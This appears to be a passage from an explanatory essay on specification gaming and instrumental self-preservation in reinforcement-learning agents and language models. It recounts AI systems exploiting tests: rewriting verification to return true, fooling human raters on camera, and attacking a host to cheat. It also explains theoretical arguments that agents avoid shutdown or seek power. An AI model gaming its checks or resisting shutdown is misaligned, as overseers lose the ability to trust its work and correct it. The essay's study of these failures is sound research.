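Agents can also find faults in software not written for research. In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete one level after another. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to score points in Q*bert and seven other Atari games.

They used an evolution strategy instead of an algorithm such as REINFORCE. The strategy starts with one network, here with about 1.7 million parameters. In each round it makes 798 copies, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and has every copy play one game. It then moves the original network towards a weighted average of the 50 copies with the highest scores. The algorithm uses only the order of the final scores, so it doesn't assign credit to individual actions.

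In one of the three training runs, the agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to 1 million points before the researchers' time limit ended the episode. The researchers did not know why the game behaved like this. The run had used 400 processors for 10 hours.

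The trained network did not trigger the bug reliably, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Eight games at nearly 1 million points and 22 low ones give an average of a little over 260,000, which fits the 263,242 that Chrabaszcz and colleagues report. Their second-best run averaged 16,673, with almost no variation from game to game. The first policy is far better by average score, even though it fails in most games. Such an unreliable policy could emerge partly because each copy plays only once per training round, so one that hits the bug by luck goes to the top of the ranking, however often it would fail in other games.

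The researchers do not report changing the game. They wanted to compare algorithms on a standard set of tests, so they counted the points and described their source. Their paper is good evidence that one training run found the bug, and they posted a video of it. It is weaker evidence about evolution in general, because their other two runs scored far lower. All three runs with a second evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, also scored far lower, and the best of them averaged 12,775.

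### A hand between the camera and the object

When people cannot write down a reward, they may be able to recognise good behaviour when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on this idea. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

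exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of 2 gives the first clip a chance of about 88%. The agent trains on the model's reward while the person keeps judging new clips.

When people reward an agent based on video of its behaviour, its objective is in effect to look right on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because the flat image gave them little information about depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

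Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person would choose between two clips at random, for example because they were tired or clicked the wrong button. Random mistakes favour each clip equally often, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the camera angle misled the evaluators in the same direction every time. More comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced the error in the reward model.

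A related failure occurred in the table-tennis game Pong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. If people judged new clips throughout training, they could mark down these rallies as soon as they appeared. This could not have helped with the hand, because each new clip would have looked just as convincing as the last.

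The evidence for the two failures also differs. Christiano and colleagues describe the Pong rallies in a NeurIPS paper, as part of an experiment in which they removed one feature of the method at a time. OpenAI presents the hand in a short passage and an animation in its post, without giving a success rate or the amount of training. For scale, OpenAI reports in the post that teaching another simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

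### Language models and the tests that grade them

The most common measurement in current work is an automated test. A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run programs. Its developers often give it a programming task and score the result by running tests on the code. They expect it to pass by writing code that works, but it may also pass by writing the expected answers directly into the code or by changing the tests. Rogero reproduces working notes that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one, the model plans to "circumvent verify to always return true", where "verify" is the function that checks its work.

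METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models often exploited gaps of this kind. For one task, which asked the model to speed up a training program, METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero gives the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To keep to the approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
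| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

No instruction brought the rate below 70%, and the rate was highest when the prompt asked the model to keep to the designer's approaches. The differences between the rows may mean little, since if METR made 20 attempts with each prompt, for instance, 80% and 70% would be only two attempts apart. The high rate across all the prompts is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single task. METR also tested models that had already finished training, so its table doesn't show how long they took to learn the behaviour.

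One explanation is that the instruction and the reward came from different sources. In training, a model earns reward when its code passes the tests, even if it violates the instructions, unless the tests can detect the violation. Rogero describes two later results that fit this explanation. The Qwen Team, which develops language models, found some evidence that successful cheating in training strengthens the habit. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 model to study what it does when the user's wishes conflict with what the grading program rewards. As training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grading program rewarded.

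Wording may matter more during training than afterwards. Anthropic found that models which had learned to exploit tests also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that it is following instructions when it does so. Rogero rates this more successful than ordinary training on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Others have found gaps in it, however, and researchers do not understand well why it works. Researchers agree more widely that making tests harder to exploit reduces the behaviour.

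The problem continued in 2026. METR found that in February and March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In July, OpenAI models under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, apparently to cheat on their tests.

### Do more capable models do this more often?

Two benchmarks for measuring the behaviour produced opposite results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed programming tasks so that no honest solution could pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers while a test requires 2 and 2 to make 5. Any model that passes must have cheated, so nobody has to interpret its code. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

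*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks that an honest programmer could complete, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models had larger gaps between the two rates.

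The two results can both be correct because the benchmarks measure different things. Suppose a model cheats only when it cannot solve a task honestly. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks it cannot solve honestly | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats when it cannot solve a task | 30% | 80% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 18% | 8% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | 30% | 80% |

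The stronger model cheats less often on ordinary tasks because it seldom needs to. Neither model can solve the impossible tasks honestly, so only the second row matters there, and the stronger model cheats more often. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero describes, models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, which gives this explanation some support.

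However, the assumption may be wrong, because an agent might also cheat on a task it could solve if cheating takes less work. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming problems. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The agent may have been able to solve some of those problems itself.

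In *SpecBench*, a program can pass tests of separate features but fail when a user combines them because of ordinary programming mistakes. Weaker models make more of these mistakes, so part of the gap for smaller models may reflect poor programming rather than any attempt to exploit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem, but only by using tasks that nobody would set in real work.

Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found a similar pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The exceptions follow company lines, so how a company trains its models probably matters as well as how capable they are. There is fairly good evidence that stronger models cheat more when they have no honest way to pass, but it's still uncertain whether they cheat more or less on ordinary tasks. Rogero is more confident that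 exploits become more sophisticated as models improve.

### Why a list of cases gives no rate

Many cases of this kind reach readers through collections, and Dharna and colleagues compiled theirs more carefully than most. Researchers contributed 16 of the 26 accounts first-hand. The rest came from papers, interviews and other public descriptions, which the authors sometimes checked with the people involved. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a system will manipulate or threaten a person. The behaviour it describes generally turned up while researchers were working on something else.

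They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may be true, but a collection of cases shows only that such behaviour happens in many kinds of system. To estimate how common it is, we would also need to know how many agents researchers trained without incident, and nobody submits those cases.

The number of accounts in a collection is roughly the number of training runs, multiplied by the share that produce an unexpected solution, the share of those solutions that somebody notices, and the share of the noticed ones that somebody reports. Suppose 1% of 100,000 runs produced an unexpected solution, and researchers noticed 26% of these and reported a tenth of what they noticed. The collection would contain 26 accounts. It would also contain 26 if 10% of 5,200 runs produced an unexpected solution, and researchers noticed half of these and reported a tenth of what they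 noticed. A reader of the collection could not tell which case was true, even though the rate of unexpected solutions is ten times higher in the second.

Cases also look more numerous than they are because different writers retell the same experiments. Rogero retells the circling boat and the hovering hand from the article by Krakovna and colleagues, and Dharna and colleagues include the hallucinating NetHack agent.

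Benchmarks count failures, but the resulting rate applies only to the tasks chosen for the benchmark. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and rated nearly 2% of them as containing severe misconduct, such as a flagrant false claim of success. METR's 80% is also a rate of misbehaviour by programming agents, but it covers different tasks and models and defines misconduct differently, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

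The cases that reach a collection are also unrepresentative. People retell stories that are strange or funny, and they investigate results that look wrong. A score of nearly 1 million in Q*bert was bound to attract attention. The NetHack agent's 30% success rate looked like progress, and the researchers discovered the hallucinations only because they then inspected the agent's behaviour. An agent that waited beside a guard would be even easier to miss, because its deliveries would arrive, its caution would look sensible, and its designers would have little reason to ask how it had learned to wait.

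## Why maximising reward can lead an agent to reduce its own risk

The delivery agent's reward has no term for safety, but its return depends on safety all the same, because an injured agent never reaches the door. An agent trained only to raise its return may therefore learn to stay out of danger. Researchers call such behaviour instrumental, meaning that it pays only because it helps the agent to obtain something else that earns reward. As an explanation of the wait beside the guard, the argument has four premises:

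1. Reward still lies ahead of the agent.
2. Harm would cut the agent off from that reward.
3. The safer route costs less in delay than it saves in risk.
4. Training found the safer route and reinforced it.

The premises about reward, harm and delay describe the task. If they are true, the safer route has the higher average return. The premise about training describes the agent's history. If it is false, the agent may never have learned to take the safer route. Any of the four premises can be false while the others are true.

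### What waiting and crossing are worth

A safe crossing is worth 10 × 0.95², or 9.03. An agent that sets out with the attacker present gets through with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so its average return is 0.512 × 9.03, or 4.62.

The wait has no fixed length, so its value takes one more line of algebra. Let W be the average return of waiting until the attacker leaves and then crossing. After one step of waiting, there is a 25% chance that the attacker has gone, and a safe crossing is then worth 9.03. Otherwise the agent is back where it started, and its prospects are worth W again. All of this comes one step later, so the discount factor applies:

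W = 0.95 × (0.25 × 9.03 + 0.75 × W)

Solving for W gives 9.03 × 0.2375 / 0.2875, or 7.46. Delay reduces the value of a safe crossing by about 17%, while danger reduces it by about 49%, so a risk-neutral agent, which maximises the average return, waits.

Danger and delay can be compared in this way because both shrink later rewards. Each exposed step multiplies later reward by 0.95 for the delay and by 0.8 for the chance of injury, for a combined factor of 0.76. Tennenholtz and colleagues applied this idea in a training algorithm. It uses records of which runs an observer stopped to estimate how likely a stop is at each point, and it discounts later reward more steeply where a stop is more likely. In their driving and arcade-style tests, it did better than methods that directly penalised the agent for being stopped.

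### When nothing lies ahead, or harm does not end it

The size of the delivery reward does not affect the agent's choice, so designers could not make the courier faster by increasing it. Raising the reward from 10 to 1,000 multiplies both returns by 100, so the agent still waits.

The timing of the reward does matter. If the designers gave the reward of 10 when the agent picked up the parcel, before it reached the guard, then waiting, crossing and being injured would all have a return of 0 from that point on. Training would not favour any of them, even though the robot would be just as breakable as before.

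A change to what happens after an injury can reverse the decision. Suppose an injured agent goes back to the guard and can try again on the next step, with the attacker still present. Let V be the value of always setting out at once under this rule. The agent delivers on its third step with probability 0.512, and otherwise starts again after one, two or three steps:

V = 4.62 + (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.95² + 0.128 × 0.95³) × V

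The bracket comes to about 0.444, so V is about 8.31. This is higher than the 7.46 for waiting, so the agent sets out at once. It suffers an average of about 0.95 injuries for every parcel it delivers, but each injury only delays it. Whoever writes the simulator may choose between ending the episode and restarting the agent for convenience, without thinking of it as a decision about safety. The agent's caution depends on that choice because training discourages damage only to the extent that it reduces reward.

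### How much delay the agent will accept

The comparison between delay and risk depends on three numbers in the set-up. Changing one at a time shows where the decision turns.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The agent sets out at once if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 | below about 0.81 |
| Chance of injury on each exposed step | 20% | below about 6.2% |
| Chance that the attacker leaves, per step of waiting | 25% | below about 5.5% |

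The discount factor is the least obvious of the three. When it is 0.8, waiting multiplies the value of a safe crossing by 0.8 × 0.25 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.500, while the danger of setting out at once still multiplies it by 0.512. A safe crossing is now worth 6.40, so setting out at once returns 3.28 on average and waiting returns 3.20. The agent therefore sets out at once, accepting a 49% chance of injury for an average gain of 0.08.

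Designers may choose a discount factor for mathematical convenience, but in the guard example it determines whether the agent looks prudent or reckless. Two teams could use the same rewards and the same building but get opposite behaviour because their discount factors differ, and neither would find the cause by reading its reward function.

### Whether training finds the wait

An agent learns to take a better route only if it tries that route often enough to find that it is better. This is likely in the original example. At the start of training, an agent might wait or set out with equal probability, both before and after the attacker leaves. Its average return is then 5.73 if it waits and 4.62 if it sets out with the attacker present. The average update therefore favours waiting from the beginning, and the gap grows as the agent becomes more consistent.

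The result changes if the attacker leaves after exactly ten steps of waiting, instead of having a 25% chance of leaving at each step. Waiting him out is worth 9.03 × 0.95¹⁰, or 5.40, which is still more than the 4.62 from setting out at once. But the coin-tossing agent waits ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. It nearly always waits a step or two and then walks out into the same danger. Its average return from waiting is about 4.19, so training makes waiting less likely. The agent may settle on setting out at once, even though waiting all ten steps would give a higher return, and it becomes less likely to discover this as it waits less often.

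For this reason, a calculation like the one above can show that waiting would increase an agent's reward, but not that a particular agent learned to wait for that reason. The agent might have learned to wait in a different situation, or it might not wait at all. Explaining a real agent's behaviour requires its training records as well as the calculation.

### A charge for every step

Designers who find an agent too slow often subtract a small penalty, c, from its reward at every step. If we remove the discount factor, this penalty is the only disadvantage of taking longer. To show its full effect, we also need to give the agent a third possible action when it is beside the guard, which is walking straight into the attacker. This ends the episode in one step, and the injury itself still gives a reward of 0.

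An agent that waits spends an average of four steps outlasting the attacker and then three crossing, so its average return is 10 − 7c. An agent that sets out at once always takes its first step, then takes its second with probability 0.8 and its third with probability 0.64. It takes 2.44 steps on average, so its average return is 5.12 − 2.44c. An agent that walks into the attacker gets a return of −c.

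| Charge per step | Wait, then cross | Set out at once | Walk into the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 3.90 | −0.50 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.68 | −1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 1.46 | −1.50 |
| 3.0 | −11.00 | −2.20 | −3.00 |
| 4.0 | −18.00 | −4.64 | −4.00 |

The designers meant the charges to make the courier faster. The agent waits while c is below about 1.07 and sets out at once when c is between about 1.07 and 3.56. Above that, it does best to run at the attacker and get injured as quickly as possible, because an injury stops the charges.

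Adding a penalty for the injury itself raises these thresholds but doesn't remove them. With a penalty of 10, the agent waits if c is below about 2.14 and seeks harm if c is above about 7.11, exactly double the earlier figures. Harm is still the best choice when c is high enough, even though the reward function now explicitly penalises it.

### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the same reversal in a much more general setting. It studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run AIXI, but researchers use it to reason about what very capable agents would do. The paper defines an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

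AIXI's model of the world assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.8, for instance, the agent has a 20% chance of observing nothing further. They prove that an agent maximising its expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and that gave a reward of 0 for ever. Nobody has to specify this reward, and the agent needs no explicit concept of death to act on it.

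Two theorems follow, both about a version of the agent that knows its environment from the start. In the first, rewards are bounded and never negative, and at least one available action has a value above 0. The agent will then never take an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and a better one is available. In the second theorem, rewards are bounded and always negative. If an action leading to certain, immediate death is available, the agent will take it, because every alternative is worth less than 0.

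In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change which policy is best. Here, the reward for death stays at 0, so shifting the other rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

In the guard example, no reward is negative when there is no charge per step, so the first theorem applies and the agent will not walk into the attacker. All the rewards are negative only when the charge, c, exceeds 10, because at lower charges the step that delivers the parcel still earns a positive reward. But the agent already seeks harm at a charge of 3.56, so always-negative rewards are sufficient but not necessary to make an agent seek death. Neither theorem shows whether the agent will wait or cross, because both concern certain death and crossing carries only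 a risk.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit the reversal. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became able to, which could limit how capable it grew. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard.

Their remaining results concern agents that have to learn how dangerous the world is. Such an agent observes only histories in which it has survived. For example, it might start by giving equal odds to two worlds that differ only in the risk of death, which is 20% at every step in one and zero in the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.8. After ten steps it gives that world a probability of about 10%, even if the dangerous world is the real one. Only its own death could correct this estimate, and it can't learn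 from that. On the path that AIXI actually follows, its estimate of the risk of death falls towards zero. It may still believe that actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

Most training avoids this trap because it continues after an injury ends an episode. The delivery agent's algorithm records a return of 0 and resets the building, so thousands of injuries can shape the final policy. A robot that learned during a single life would have no such record, and every lucky crossing would make it more confident.

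### Caution from the agent's own mistakes

Some agents keep away from danger because of how they learn. The standard demonstration is cliff walking, a textbook task in which an agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff along the edge between them. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path runs right beside the cliff.

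While learning, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that it keeps exploring. Two algorithms that differ in one term learn different paths. Both keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each square, and both update an estimate using the reward just received and the value of the next square. Q-learning values that square by the best action available there:

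reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next square)

Sarsa, named after the sequence "state, action, reward, state, action", uses the action that the agent goes on to take, which may be a random one:

reward + γ × (estimate for the action actually taken next)

Q-learning learns the path along the cliff edge, which is the best path for an agent that never moves at random. This agent sometimes does, so it sometimes falls. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. The agent moves at random on one step in ten, in any of four directions, so it has about a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square beside the cliff. Each fall loses 100 or more in reward, an average loss of at least 2.5 per square. Walking one row further from the cliff adds two moves to the whole journey.

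Sarsa takes the detour because it has learned how often its random exploratory moves make it fall. If the agent gradually stops making those moves, both algorithms settle on the path along the edge. An observer who saw only the detour might mistake it for a lasting preference for safety. The reward also differs from the delivery agent's because it includes an explicit penalty for falling.

In the guard example, random exploration slightly lowers the value of waiting, because an agent that tries to wait but acts at random one time in ten will occasionally walk out to the attacker. Counting these accidents, as Sarsa would, lowers the value from 7.46 to about 7.13. That is still well above 4.62, so both algorithms would learn to wait. Exploration makes an agent more cautious only when it can avoid places where a random move does damage.

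### Objectives that contain caution

So far the agent has been risk-neutral. It waits because waiting has the higher average return, and it would choose a gamble with a slightly better average however bad the losing outcome was. A designer can instead give it a risk-averse objective, so that it accepts a lower average return to avoid bad outcomes. One common choice is to maximise conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst quarter.

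The two objectives lead to different choices at a discount factor of 0.8, where the risk-neutral agent sets out at once. Crossing fails 48.8% of the time, so its worst quarter of episodes is all injuries and averages 0. The agent that waits always delivers, and its worst outcomes are long delays. Its worst quarter consists of the episodes in which the attacker is still there after five waits, about 23.7% of the total, and a small share of those in which he leaves at the fifth wait.

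| Discount factor 0.8 | Average return | Average of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Set out at once | 3.28 | 0 |
| Wait, then cross | 3.20 | 1.10 |

The risk-averse agent waits, giving up 0.08 of return on average to avoid episodes that return zero. The reward function is unchanged and still has no term for injury, but the training objective now combines the returns of different episodes in a different way. Someone looking for the source of the caution would therefore have to read the objective as well as the reward function.

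Designers can also make survival the only objective. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) proposes a replacement for the hand-made rewards in earlier work on robots that have to keep themselves running. It shows that an agent can pursue long-term survival with standard reinforcement learning if the reward at each step is the logarithm of its chance of surviving that step. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so these rewards add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving all the steps. For example, three exposed steps with an 80% chance of survival each give a total reward of 3 × ln 0.8, or about −0.67, which is the logarithm of 0.512, the chance of surviving all three.

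With this reward, the delivery agent would never set out while the attacker was present, and would have no reason to once he had gone, because delivering the parcel would earn it nothing. It would be safe but useless, like the agent that collected a bonus for every step it stayed alive. The original agent values its survival only as a means of delivering the parcel, so it leaves the guard as soon as the danger has passed.

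Yoshida's rewards are also never positive, since the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. His sum covers a fixed number of steps, so death does not cut it short. If a designer used the same reward but ended the episode at death, the agent would avoid all later negative rewards by dying, which is the problem Martin and colleagues describe.

### From one courier to most goals

The guard example concerns one reward in one building, but some researchers claim more broadly that agents with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its builders took special care. He argues more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay switched on, because it cannot play chess when it is off.

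This argument relies on the same premises about reward and harm as the guard example, with chess games in place of a parcel. A related text, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), extends it to a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the machine. Because the robot's goal gives no negative weight to killing, permanently stopping him could become a subgoal too. The argument doesn't estimate how many games the robot would have to give up to protect its plug. If the number were large, the robot might play more chess by accepting the risk, just as the delivery agent sets out when waiting takes too long. The claim also allows for exceptions. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* defines such drives as tendencies that nearly any AI system would have by default, unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Designers can also counteract one by accident, as the penalty per step shows.

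Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the general claim into mathematics. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

The average is over many possible reward functions. V(s) is the best return the agent could get under each one, starting from state s. R(s) is the reward of s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3, whether or not γ is close to 1.

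Turner and colleagues reach conclusions about "most" goals by rearranging a reward function in every possible way, so that the same rewards fall on different states, and counting how many arrangements make each action the best one. The guard example is small enough to do by hand if the agent keeps collecting the reward of its final state and doesn't discount future rewards. The agent can end up at the door, injured, or permanently beside the guard. A reward of 10 can go on any of these three states.

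| Where the 10 is | Wait until the attacker leaves | Set out at once |
|---|---|---|
| At the door | 10 | 5.12 |
| Beside the guard | 10 | 0 |
| In being injured | 0 | 4.88 |

Waiting is better in two arrangements out of three, because it leaves the agent free to choose between the door and the guard. This majority grows when waiting gives the agent more places to go. In the video game Pac-Man, the game enters a single "game over" state when a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, avoiding immediate death is best under most arrangements of rewards, including many unrelated to Pac-Man's real scoring.

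### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such counts reveal much about any actual agent. An agent maximises the reward it has, and an agent with a rearranged reward is a different agent. In the table above, one of the three arrangements rewards injury, which no courier company would do, and another rewards the courier for never leaving the guard. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their count weights all arrangements equally, although designers are more likely to write some than others and usually try to write a good one.

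Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone defines the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The guard example works the same way. Suppose we divide "injured" into ten hospital rooms, let an injured agent move freely among them, and allow the reward of 10 to be in any of them. There are now twelve possible arrangements, and risking injury is better in ten of them.

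Thorstad sees two possible replies, both of which weaken the argument. If agents really would prefer Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by offering it to them. If a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of states is weak evidence, including in the original count against shutdown. This is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't affect the delivery agent's reason for waiting, which came from a known reward and known odds. That calculation gives the same answer however many rooms the hospital has.

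He also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent may benefit from surviving but still not protect itself by any means necessary. The delivery agent has no such competing values unless its designers put them into the reward.

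*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies another limit of the theorems, which assume an agent that maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. The delivery agent meets this assumption by design, but other AI systems may not. The paper still finds something importantly right in the idea that power is useful for many goals.

The remaining gap is that training may not produce the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when their performance is superhuman, but they expect their main conclusions to hold for learned policies too. Those conclusions might not hold in the example of the attacker who leaves after exactly ten steps, where the optimal policy waits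 for him to leave but the trained agent may learn to set out at once.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to close part of this gap. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function picked at random from all those under which its behaviour in training would have been the best possible. This may not be the reward it was trained on. They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

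The proof takes any of these reward functions under which shutting down is best, and swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state that the agent could visit again and again. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can now collect the same amount repeatedly by staying on, so staying on becomes the better choice if the discount factor is high enough. The swap doesn't affect anything that happened in training, so the new reward function fits the training record as well as the old one did. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n out of every n + 1 of these reward functions, or at least 90% for nine states.

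Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and hope later work will relax them. Rewards must not be negative, which excludes agents that are penalised for every step. The new situation must be so different that the agent cannot get from it to any state it saw in training. The hardest assumption to accept is that the goal is chosen at random, because training may favour some of the goals that fit the agent's past behaviour over others. An agent that has always delivered parcels may be much more likely to have learned "reach the door" than an arbitrary goal that also fits its behaviour. The 90% is a share of possible goals, so if training does favour some of them, the chance that a trained agent avoids shutdown could be far higher or far lower.

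## Recorded cases of agents avoiding harm or seeking it

If future reward gives an agent a reason to avoid danger, researchers should sometimes see trained agents avoid it. No known case matches the guard example exactly, but several recorded cases share part of it. In some, reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, while in others it came from evolution, a search program, a programmer's rule or the earlier training of a language model. These origins can be impossible to tell apart on video, so the table lists them, along with how harm entered each objective.

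| Behaviour | Origin | How harm entered the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for another agent to cross | Reinforcement learning | Large penalty for a collision |
| Hiding behind a barrier | Reinforcement learning | Penalty of 1 for each capture |
| Gathering in a flock | Reinforcement learning | Reward of 1 per step alive, penalty of 1,000 for capture |
| Leaving a battle to the game's own program | Reinforcement learning | Through the result of the battle |
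| Preventing fireballs | Evolution, inside a learned model of a game | Survival time was the whole score |
| Pausing Tetris before a loss | Search | Through a measure of winning inferred from human play |
| Dying to repeat a level | Reinforcement learning | Through game points gained or lost |
| Moving towards adults | Programmers' rule | Through an estimated risk of abuse |
| Refusing to cross poison | Language model's earlier training | No reward, but a warning in the instructions |

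### Waiting for another agent to cross

The closest match is a small experiment in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025). Two agents share a 64-by-64 grid. Each starts on one edge and must reach the opposite one to earn a reward. It receives a large penalty for colliding with the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame until it arrives. Both agents use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates in ordinary Q-learning.

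When the agents started face to face, one learned to walk straight ahead and the other to step aside. When their paths crossed at right angles, one again walked straight, while the other waited for it to pass before crossing. Neither agent had an advantage at the start. The agent that happened to find its target edge first learned the direct route, and the other learned to give way to it.

The rewards explain why this arrangement lasts. An agent gets the highest reward for going straight without a collision, a little less for giving way, and the least for colliding. It therefore does better to give way if the other agent is going straight, and to go straight if the other is giving way. Neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. Biologists use a game with the same structure, called Hawks and Doves, to study contests between animals.

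As in the guard example, the agent that waits gives up a little time because the danger will soon pass, but here the reward penalises the danger directly. That penalty may not have been necessary. Suppose that reaching the edge adds 10 to the return, each frame subtracts 0.01, and there is no discounting. A straight crossing of 64 frames returns 9.36, and a crossing after a five-frame wait returns 9.31. A collision halfway across ends the episode, so even without a penalty of its own it would return −0.32, far less than waiting.

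Reddi and Vinnicombe did not train agents without the penalty, so this remains a calculation. They also don't report the reward sizes, success rates or number of training runs. Their paper shows that an agent can learn to wait for a danger to pass, but not how reliably agents learn to do so.

### Hiding that cost more than it saved

*Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM* (Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall, 2022) describes an agent-based model (ABM), a simulation of many interacting individuals, in which prey could hide from a predator behind barriers that blocked both movement and sight. The predator followed fixed rules, wandering at random until it saw a prey agent and then chasing it. The prey gained 1 for each good object they collected, lost 0.2 for each bad one, and lost 1 each time the predator caught them. The prey learned by proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that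 limits how much each update can change the policy.

In one recorded episode, a prey agent moved to the far side of the nearest barrier when the predator came into view, and stayed there with its back to the wall. In another, a prey agent kept a barrier between itself and the approaching predator until the predator had passed. The reward had no term for standing behind a barrier. However, the researchers had predicted hiding and added the barriers to test for it, so it was not an unexpected solution.

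They also trained some prey without the predator and introduced it afterwards. The next table gives averages over 50 test runs for each group, with the predator present in every test. The net score applies the training rewards and penalties to the totals.

| Training | Good objects | Bad objects | Captures | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 steps with the predator | 327 | 320 | 55 | 207 |
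| 1 million steps with the predator | 779 | 707 | 73 | 565 |
| 1 million steps without the predator | 1,477 | 505 | 102 | 1,274 |

After a million steps, prey that had trained with the predator were captured 29% less often than prey that had never met it, but their net score was less than half as high. They avoided about 29 captures, worth 29 points, while collecting about 697 fewer good objects. Olmez and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to avoid the predator in a way that reduced their foraging.

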